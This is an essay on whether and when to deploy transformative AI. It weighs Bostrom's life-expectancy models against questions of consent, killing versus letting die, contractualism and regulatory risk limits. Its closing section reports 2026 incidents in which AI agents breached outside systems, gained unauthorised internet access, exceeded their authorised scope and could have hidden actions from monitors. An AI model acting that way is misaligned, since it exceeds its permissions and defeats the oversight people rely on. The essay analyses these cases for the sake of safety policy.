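Bostrom's paper allows a wider reading of the catastrophe probability, as the expected share of people who die. A commenter on the forum version objected that, on this reading, the life-expectancy rule would justify killing 97% of humanity if the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40. The commenter thought almost everyone would find this horrible.

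He then argued that a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone is even worse than the massacre, because the 3% who survive the massacre could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations and rejects the massacre should reject the launch too. Choosing the survivors at random, or keeping families together, would make the massacre fairer without making it acceptable.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at catastrophe risks of up to 97%, not that such risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance. A random draw also gives people equal chances but "radically uneven" outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

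The first reply is fair to the simple model, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The commenter also pointed out that the timing model has the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal time to launch under that model is when the risk reaches 32%. Launching then is equivalent, by the model's own measure, to killing about a third of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest.

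Bostrom is right that the outcomes differ, because some people in the massacre gain centuries from others' deaths, whereas nobody benefits from a launch that kills everyone. In *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013), Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that a planner should not approve a gamble that improves everyone's prospects if she knows she would reject it once she had all the facts. A planner who knew the names of the 97% might well refuse to kill them, so she should also refuse before the draw. If she knew how the launch would turn out, she would go ahead if it was safe and refuse if it was not, so the argument rules out the massacre but not the launch.

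However, this defence covers only launches that kill everyone or no one. A takeover that killed half of humanity and gave the other half very long lives would have the same uneven outcome as the commenter's deal. Bostrom's wider definition of the probability of catastrophe includes such cases.

Giving more weight to the worst off doesn't fully capture the commenter's objection either. If Fleurbaey's rule uses the square root and counts the dead as zero, the 97% massacre scores only 1.3, compared with 40 for leaving everyone alone. But killing up to 83% of people would still score higher than leaving everyone alone. Anyone who finds a 32% massacre unacceptable probably objects to killing anyone for the benefit of others, and no set of weights on life-years can represent that objection.

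### Who would get the treatments?

In Bostrom's models, everyone alive at a successful launch has the same life expectancy of 1,400 years. But the poor and the sick might not get the life-extending treatments, and anyone who didn't would have borne the risk without the benefit. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) describes a familiar version of this problem, in which a few people bear the risks of a power plant while others get the benefits. With transformative AI, everyone would bear the risk, and perhaps only a small group would benefit.

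Expected life-years are a poor test of whether the gains are shared fairly. At a 20% launch risk, someone with 40 years left gains expected life-years if their chance of treatment is above 0.74%. A launch could therefore raise everyone's life expectancy even if more than 99% of the survivors went untreated. The chance of treatment does affect the best launch date. In Bostrom's basic model with a 10% yearly cut in risk, the launch threshold is 19% for someone certain of treatment, 15% for someone with a one-in-ten chance, and 5% for someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

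Past treatments reached poor countries late. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but by 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, out of some four million who needed treatment. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had. Price was only part of the difficulty in both cases. Patents, export limits and weak clinics could still delay access even if superintelligence lowered production costs, though it might make treatments so cheap that these precedents no longer apply.

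Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone exposed to the risk should share in the gains. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would bear her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a "commensurate portion" of the benefits. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for a risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm, for example because it would kill them. The principle has limits, since charging innovators for every risk without crediting them for the benefits to others could discourage useful work.

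The compensation would have to come almost entirely out of the gains from success. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a 10% risk of death would call for about $1 million per person, roughly 70 times the world's annual output per head. No developer could pay that in advance. The girl in Azerbaijan would therefore receive nothing if the launch failed, and if it succeeded, she would depend on a promise from people who no longer needed her cooperation. Even a reliable promise might not replace her consent.

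Bostrom and colleagues think enormous economic growth would make it cheap to provide for everyone. If the world economy became 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year and provide advanced healthcare. They argue that whether the rich give anything at all would then matter more than how generous they are. They also see a reason to agree now to share the gains. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so even selfish countries and firms might want insurance against losing out.

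This argument is about what the winners should do and could afford, and it doesn't show that they would do it. The required growth would also take time. Six or so doublings would take about six years if the economy doubled every year, and about a third of today's 80-year-olds would die in the meantime. Bostrom would hurry for the sake of the old and the sick, but an early launch would help them only if they got the treatments well before sharing them became cheap.

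## May a risk be imposed on everyone without their consent?

Nobody has asked people such as a girl in an Azerbaijani village whether they accept their share of the danger from advanced AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI developers unfavourably with a reckless taxi driver who does at least ask the passengers. You are in the taxi with your two closest relatives when it reaches a canal bridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

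Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström dated the paper 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. He argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had even more reason for restraint than the driver. The driver knew the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. A crash would kill four people, while a rogue AI might kill eight billion. Altman had also asked few, if any, of those eight billion people for their consent.

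The taxi case is a poor guide to how much risk is worth taking. A passenger with 40 years left who takes a 1% chance of death loses 0.4 years on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. A launch with the same risk would carry the same average loss but, by Bostrom's estimate, gain more than a thousand years. A closer comparison would be a taxi taking a dying passenger to hospital with two healthy relatives. Jumping the gap might be her best chance but too risky for them. The driver would then have even more reason to ask them all first, because their interests differ.

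### One patient and eight billion

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without permission commits battery, even if the operation succeeds. Doctors may presume consent when a patient is unconscious and will die without treatment, but most of the people whom an AI launch would endanger are able to give or refuse consent. The surgery analogy can therefore show that a launch is in people's interest, but not that anyone may proceed without their consent.

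In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom added that processes that aren't fully legitimate would probably determine the outcome, so he was more interested in how people might nudge it. One can reasonably study which choice serves people best without settling who should make it, as long as nobody treats his answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

Häggström recognises that medical consent is hard to extend to a whole population. A patient who refuses an operation stops only her own operation, but if everyone had the same power over deployment, one refusal would stop it for the whole world. If one person in a million refused, there would be about 8,000 refusals. He expects that such a rule would have halted technological progress. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that a weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out of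 it.

Häggström asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2026, he specified that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also wrote that his earlier paper insists on informed consent, but that overstates what the paper says.

### Killing and letting die

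The life-year calculations give the same weight to people killed by a failed launch and people who die of other causes during a delay. Many philosophers think that killing people is harder to justify than letting them die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that a person can kill someone without intending to or being certain that the victim will die. A driver who runs someone over by accident has killed them, and so has a poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing. A developer who launches an AI in the hope of curing everyone, at a 1% risk of killing them, kills them if the launch goes wrong.

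James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no importance in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn answered that our right not to be harmed is stronger than our right to be helped, so overriding it takes more justification. Smith and Jones may still be equally bad, because neither had any justification.

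Frances Kamm's test avoids the problem of wicked motives. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it towards five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, it would be permissible to divert the trolley or to leave it alone, but Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not divert it.

We can add this difference to the timing model by counting each death that the launch causes as w deaths from other causes. With the simplified model and the actual death rate, the launch threshold becomes

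p* = m0/[w(m0 + r)]

The break-even risk changes too. Compared with never launching, the average person loses 40 years if the launch fails and gains 1,360 if it succeeds, so the two options are equally good when 40wp = 1,360(1 − p).

| Weight of a death caused by the launch (w) | Launch threshold | Delay from a 20% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 10 years | 97% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 17 years | 94% |
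| 5 | 1.3% | 26 years | 87% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 32 years | 77% |

Someone who thinks killing is ten times as bad as letting die should wait three decades instead of one, but should still prefer a launch with a 70% risk to no launch. People who regard the right not to be killed as a constraint will reject that preference. They believe that benefits to some people, however large, do not justify killing others, so no value of w represents their view.

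### When blocking a cure is a harm

The best reply is that delay can also be a harmful act. One participant in the forum discussion imagined someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop a life-saving operation. If the patient died, the gunman would plainly have harmed them, and the participant thought the same of a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. He added that if he died of cancer because someone had prevented the cure, he would not care whether they called it a harm or a forgone benefit.

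Another participant answered that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has harmed nobody. Both examples are persuasive, because they describe different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jonathan Bennett's case of a donor who telephones to cancel a payment that would have saved a starving child. The donor has acted, but has arguably only let the child die, since the money was the donor's own. A developer that holds back its own system resembles the donor, while a government that forbids the launch looks more like the gunman.

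The line between withdrawing help and blocking a rescue is not always clear. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, a forum post that challenges the distinction, a financial adviser misunderstands his client and sets off to donate the client's money to save someone's life. If the client calls him back, it is hard to say which the client has done. Cancelling a launch that a developer has already promised to the sick raises the same difficulty.

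However, blocking a rescue is wrong only if the rescuer was entitled to carry it out. Philippa Foot described rescuers who are driving to save five people and can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. They may not drive on, and a police officer who stopped them would not wrong the five. The surgeon at gunpoint was endangering only a patient who had presumably consented. If the operation also had a 20% chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, stopping it would look more like protecting the other people there.

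In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a US federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that have passed only early safety tests. Many people find that decision harsh, since such drugs endanger only those who choose to take them. Patients who want transformative AI launched early have a weaker claim, because the launch would also endanger people who would rather wait.

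The reply therefore shows that a ban on launching needs justification, and that the dying have a serious complaint if the ban lasts longer than safety requires. It does not show that a ban is as wrong as a failed launch.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Under contractualism, each person's complaint is considered separately, not added to other people's. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, a small benefit to each of a million people cannot outweigh one person's grave loss, because no single beneficiary has a complaint as strong as the victim's.

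Risk makes this harder to apply, because we must decide whether people's complaints depend on their prospects or on what eventually happens to them. Scanlon originally took the second, ex post view and did not discount a harm for being unlikely. That view makes air travel hard to justify, because a falling aircraft will someday kill someone on the ground, whose complaint is far stronger than that of any traveller who would have to take the train if flying were banned. Scanlon later gave up this position.

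*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (Aaron James, 2012) and *Contractualism and Social Risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) defend versions of the ex ante view. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, so on the ex ante view nobody can reasonably reject it, even though about a thousand children will die.

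This reasoning would justify a launch that improved everyone's prospects, but no launch date is best for everyone. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. A 20-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving a launch now and a 95% chance of reaching and surviving one in 20 years. For an 80-year-old, the chances are 80% and 7%. Waiting therefore costs the 80-year-old 73 percentage points, while launching now costs the 20-year-old 15, so the older person's complaint is almost five times as strong. If we may not add complaints together, the stronger complaint prevails even if 20-year-olds greatly outnumber 80-year-olds. A theory designed to protect individuals from the majority therefore seems to favour launching now for the sake of those closest to death.

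The answer changes if killing is worse than letting die. An immediate launch raises the 20-year-old's risk of being killed by about 18 percentage points. If being killed counts about 2.6 times as much as dying of natural causes, the two complaints are equal, and at any higher weight the 20-year-old's is stronger.

Returning to the ex post view does little to help opponents of an early launch. Suppose we discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. A launch kills everyone or no one, so its victims' complaint is weighted by the probability of catastrophe. But some of the world's eight billion people are certain to die during a delay, and their complaint keeps most of its weight.

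Contractualists also have trouble explaining what is especially bad about extinction. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that people who never come to exist cannot reject a principle, and that the loss of humanity or its civilisation does not in itself wrong anyone. In her view, causing extinction is wrong because living people may die early, suffer, or lose their reasons to carry on.

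Emma Curran, in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), argues that people in the far future have only very weak claims on us to reduce catastrophic risks, whether we judge those claims ex ante or ex post, because each person is very unlikely to benefit from any particular effort. On her view, these weak claims also cannot be added together to make a stronger one.

These arguments remove the largest term from the impersonal case for waiting but leave the objection to an unsafe launch largely intact. Curran's argument is about failing to help people who may live later, whereas the people a launch would kill are alive now and can each object on their own behalf.

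### Rights and the exchange of risks

If we have a right not to be killed, we might also have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this second right would be hard to limit, because almost every activity carries some small chance of killing a bystander. He proposed that society may forbid some dangerous acts but must sometimes compensate the people the ban disadvantages. For example, a driving ban seriously disadvantages someone with epilepsy in daily life, so the people it makes safer owe that person compensation. Nozick deliberately excluded from compensation anyone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people without their consent.

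On Nozick's account, a developer forbidden to launch would probably receive no compensation, since building superintelligence is not an ordinary part of life. The dying would receive none either, because Nozick compensates people for losing the freedom to act, not for losing what someone else might have done for them. That seems too harsh. If some people wait for their own safety while others die, there is a good case that they owe those others something, such as much more spending on medicine and cryonics.

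Hansson gives a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me and we both benefit from cars.

Strict rules against imposing risk without consent need not forbid ordinary activities such as driving. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000. People put up with that risk partly because most of them use roads, and because they can vote for lower speed limits or safer cars. A launch with a 1% risk of killing everyone would expose each person to as much danger as 70 years of traffic, all at once, and nobody outside a few companies could impose a similar risk in return.

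Hansson's rule allows some launches. A low-risk launch would be to most people's advantage if they got the treatments, and a binding agreement to share the gains would make the exchange fairer. But the rule makes sharing the gains a condition of the launch, whereas Bostrom's models assume it. The rule also requires an advantage for each person, so a high average life expectancy would not be enough.

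### What life-years leave out

Scheffler's claim that our projects depend on a human future also affects what living people could lose. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that valuing something includes wanting it to last. People who love a language, a craft or a religious tradition want others to carry it on after their own deaths. Most such things survive the ordinary deaths that occur while deployment is delayed, but a catastrophe would end all of them, including those valued by people who would have died the following week.

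A successful launch might also end some traditions. One forum commenter pointed out that many people, religious or not, are wary of transformative technology and associate it with Icarus, Frankenstein or the Tower of Babel. He thought superintelligence and biological immortality might clash with their preferences almost as much as the end of humanity would.

Kulveit mentioned a more modest wish, to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better, and that most people already don't understand how most devices and some institutions work. That is a fair answer about understanding, but someone attached to a way of life may want to keep it rather than have its replacement clearly explained.

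Most people care more about their families than about traditions. Bostrom thinks concern for kin is "roughly a wash" between old and young, and finds it equally unclear whether concern for friends favours either group.

Whether the old and the young disagree about when to launch depends on what they want for their families. Take an 80-year-old and her 20-year-old grandson who each care as much about the other's survival as their own. If the risk from launching is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year, each has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. After a five-year delay, his chance would be 88%, but hers would be only 64% because she may die before the launch. Both should therefore prefer to launch now, since she would lose more from the delay than he would gain.

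Now suppose they most want someone in the family to live on. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of this, and launching after 20 years gives about 95%, so both should wait. Bostrom's cancellation works for the wish that each relative live a long life, but wanting one's family or the world to continue is a reason to delay at any age. He acknowledged on the forum that wanting the world not to end belongs to the analysis he had set aside.

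### What people say they would accept

Häggström doubts that Bostrom's model describes what most people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, and the surveys below include only related questions.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unsafe AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

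Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Given two options, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults similar questions for Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI that is smarter than people. Sponsors choose the questions, and people are likely to say yes when asked whether something should be safe. Gallup's question is better because it mentions a drawback, slower development, but it doesn't mention the lives that earlier cures might save.

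In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race. About 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The poll measured worry rather than willingness to take a risk.

People's interest in much longer lives depends heavily on how the question describes those lives. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how long they would like to live. When the question guaranteed mental and physical health, about four in five chose 120 years or more. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said they would want the treatments and 56% said they would not, though 68% thought most other people would.

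Donner's question is closer to Bostrom's assumption of lasting youth. But many people who would accept such a life if offered it might refuse to risk everyone's survival to get it. A useful survey would tell people how many deaths are likely under each launch date, then ask them to choose between the dates.

The surveys also provide little evidence about opinion in most of the world. Häggström claims a "silent majority" for slowing down only in the West, but his later test requires a majority of all humanity. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about existing products, but the difference suggests that American opinion is a poor proxy for the world's.

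Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not reflect their interests. People may misjudge how risky AI is or how good life after a launch would be, or they may give the answer that sounds respectable. This is a reason to inform people before asking them. Setting their answers aside would be what Häggström calls paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he does reject using it to justify a 95% risk of killing everyone for the sake of very long lives.

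### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, includes consent in its criterion for deployment. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty with the same aim, reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

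Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to be safe, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should face. Requiring public acceptance as well prevents experts from accepting a risk on everyone's behalf. The scientific condition is still needed because public support does not make a system safe, and an enthusiastic public could otherwise overrule the evidence.

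The statement does not specify a maximum probability of catastrophe, what share of scientists would make a consensus, or how much public support is needed and from which public. If a minority of scientists can never be satisfied, the conditional ban becomes permanent. The statement also does not mention the people who would die during the ban, although the treaty proposal acknowledges that stopping would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI.

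The ban also applies earlier than most criteria because it covers development as well as deployment, so it rules out Bostrom's plan of building the system quickly and then pausing to study it. If much of the evidence for a consensus could come only from studying the finished system, the ban would keep scientists from getting that evidence. But if a finished system is already dangerous in the laboratory, as Hunt and Yampolskiy believe, then building it exposes the public to the risk, and asking for consent only before deployment would be too late.

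### What a vote could authorise

A worldwide vote would have more authority than a decision by one company or government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which examines whether a superintelligence could legitimately govern people, reviews several theories of why. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise, and giving everyone a vote does this. Daniel Viehoff argues that expert knowledge does not by itself give anyone political authority, so a planner who had worked out the best launch date for everyone would still need permission to act on it.

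Voting could settle a dispute about timing. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and every adult votes for the date that maximises their own life expectancy. The median adult is a little over 40, so a majority would back a delay of about 13 years. Around 70% of people now aged 80 would die before the launch. People that age would have lost a fair vote, but they could still ask for better medical care during the delay.

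It is much less clear that a majority could authorise a serious risk of killing everyone. If 60% of people agree to an operation, the other 40% have not consented to it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarises John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Citizens can endorse majority rule over taxes partly because the losers keep their basic rights and can try again at the next election, which they could not do if a launch killed everyone. A two-thirds requirement would reduce the number of unwilling people but could still leave up to 2.7 billion.

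Around 2.4 billion people are under 18 and could not vote in most countries. They have the most to gain from waiting, so their parents would have to vote with their interests in mind. People not yet born could not vote either.

A vote for delay has a similar defect, since it would bind sick people who wanted to accept the risk of launching. If killing is no worse than letting die, the people outvoted in either case have the same kind of complaint, and neither launching nor waiting is the default. If killing is worse, waiting is the default, and those who want to launch need the others' permission.

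Permission also covers only what people knew when they gave it. Voters who approve a launch at a 1% risk, expecting to receive treatment, have not approved a launch at a 20% risk or one that reserves treatment for the rich. The ballot would have to name a particular system, an independent estimate of its risk and a binding plan for sharing the benefits, and the approval would have to lapse if later tests showed a higher risk.

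## Should acceptable risk have a fixed limit, even when others may deploy first?

Regulators of dangerous industries usually set a maximum probability of harm rather than putting each plant to a vote. With few exceptions, they forbid anything riskier, however useful it would be. A similar limit on transformative AI would apply regardless of what voters wanted or how many people were waiting for its cures.

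### What regulators tolerate

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year.

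The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, which comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission also aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

Proposed limits on extinction risk are much lower. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. Adrian Kent examined the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). He concluded that the highest risk consistent with radiation policy was about one in 10^15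 a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

In December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index, Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He said this limit was in line with requirements for nuclear reactors, but it is 10,000 times lower than the US goal for core damage and 50 times lower than the US goal for a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident.

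A stricter limit makes sense for a larger accident, but we can't work out how much stricter from existing rules. HSE's limit for large accidents allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Keeping that average for an accident that kills eight billion people gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants requires an accident ten times as large to be a hundred times less likely, which would give a limit of one in 6 × 10^22 a year. Neither rule was meant for extinction, and the two limits differ by a factor of 80 billion.

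### Limits made for optional hazards

The table below compares these limits with the thresholds from expected-value models. It assumes that the catastrophe probability starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and it applies Russell's and Kent's yearly limits to a single launch.

| Highest acceptable risk | Where it comes from | Wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | Life-years of people now alive, actual death rate | 11 years |
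| 0.94% | Survival of humanity, 0.1% yearly background risk | 29 years |
| 0.4% | HSE's limit for the public, added up over 40 years | 37 years |
| 3 in a million | Compton | 105 years |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell | 160 years |
| 1 in 10^15 | Kent | 313 years |

HSE's limits for individuals are fairly close to the expected-value thresholds. Over 40 years, the limit for the public adds up to a 0.4% risk of death, and the higher limit for workers adds up to 3.9%. The large gap appears only when the limit also accounts for how many people would die at once.

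Nuclear limits suit choices where refusal is fairly safe, since a town that rejects a reactor can get its electricity elsewhere. But everyone now alive would die during a 160-year wait for AI unless ordinary medicine improved greatly, and humanity might not last that long either. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an 85% chance of surviving a 160-year wait and the launch, compared with 96% if it launched after 29 years, so Russell's limit would make extinction more likely.

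This result depends on the background risk. If the only other danger were natural disasters, with a risk of about one in a million a year, the launch threshold for humanity's survival would be roughly 1 in 100,000, which is still a thousand times higher than Russell's limit.

Russell could reasonably reply that he wants developers to build a different kind of system whose safety they can prove, and doesn't expect the risk from today's systems to fall by a tenth each year until they qualify. If safety work halved the risk every year, a system would meet his limit after 24 years. The limit is a sensible design target, but it is hard to defend as a rule for deployment if no provably safe design appears.

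Medicine has no comparable ceiling. Doctors offer donor stem-cell transplants to people with leukaemia even though the treatment itself has historically killed more than one recipient in ten. They do so because the disease is deadly and the patient agrees. HSE also lets an activity exceed the upper limits when there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

A looser limit could still be useful. Expected-value rules depend on claims about future benefits, and the people making them may profit from a launch. Under these rules, a developer who predicts longer and better lives can justify more risk, but a ceiling of 4% would stay the same. If the risk starts at 20%, this ceiling would postpone the launch from about eight years to 15, and people now alive would lose little from the delay.

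### When to prepare for the worst

The precautionary principle is sometimes understood as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapts conditions from John Rawls under which this rule is reasonable:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
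2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that the rule doesn't require precautions against every imaginable disaster.

The third condition holds for an early launch, and the first largely holds too. The second fails if the cautious option is never to launch. People who expect to die of cancer within a year care a great deal about a cure, and never launching does not guarantee them an acceptable minimum. Their worst outcome is early death with or without a launch, so maximin applied to each person gives no reason to prefer either option.

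The principle works better for a delay and for humanity as a whole. A delay only postpones the benefits for most young people and for later generations, so they give up little by waiting. Extinction at launch is also much worse for humanity than another decade of ordinary deaths. But an engineered pandemic might cause extinction during that decade, and if we count this as a realistic outcome, waiting has the same worst case as launching. Gardiner's conditions support a delay if the other extinction risks are remote. They don't support a permanent ban, and even with a delay, the old and sick would have to give up something that matters greatly to them.

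### Can anyone apply a number?

Many critics object that nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well enough to compare it with any limit. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to debate such probabilities for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

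This uncertainty matters more for moderate limits than for very strict ones. With a 1% limit, the two groups could reach opposite conclusions. But even the superforecasters' figure, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 5,000 times Russell's much stricter limit.

A different problem with a very strict limit is that no argument may be reliable enough to show that a system meets it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that a calculation of a tiny risk may contain a mistake. Suppose the limit is one in a hundred million and a proof puts a system's risk at that level, but one such proof in a thousand is seriously flawed, and a system with a flawed proof has a 1% risk. The overall risk is then at least one in 100,000, a thousand times the limit. Nuclear engineers have had similar trouble with much simpler machines. At least five power reactors have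 melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, although the US goal is one per 10,000.

When nobody can estimate the risk, requiring developers to show that a system is safe would block deployment, while requiring regulators to show that it is dangerous would allow it. Nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on the operator, which seems right for AI too, since developers know the most about their systems. But a standard of proof that nobody could meet would amount to a ban, so a regulator would have to say in advance what evidence would be enough.

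### What developers use instead

AI developers mostly base their risk thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the probability of catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could create new ways. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability.

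The advantage of this approach is that testers can observe capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

These thresholds trigger precautions but don't forbid release. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers two days later. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Someone has to judge whether the safeguards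 for such a model are good enough, and the framework sets no maximum probability of failure.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The same danger could therefore justify a pause when Anthropic is ahead but not when a rival is close behind.

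### The pauses of 2026

Developers did pause in 2026, mostly after their models had escaped controls. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 18 August 2026). The overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is about 20% of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also found that its models had breached outside organisations, and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

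On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported that month.

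OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after setting teams of agents to attack its defences and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

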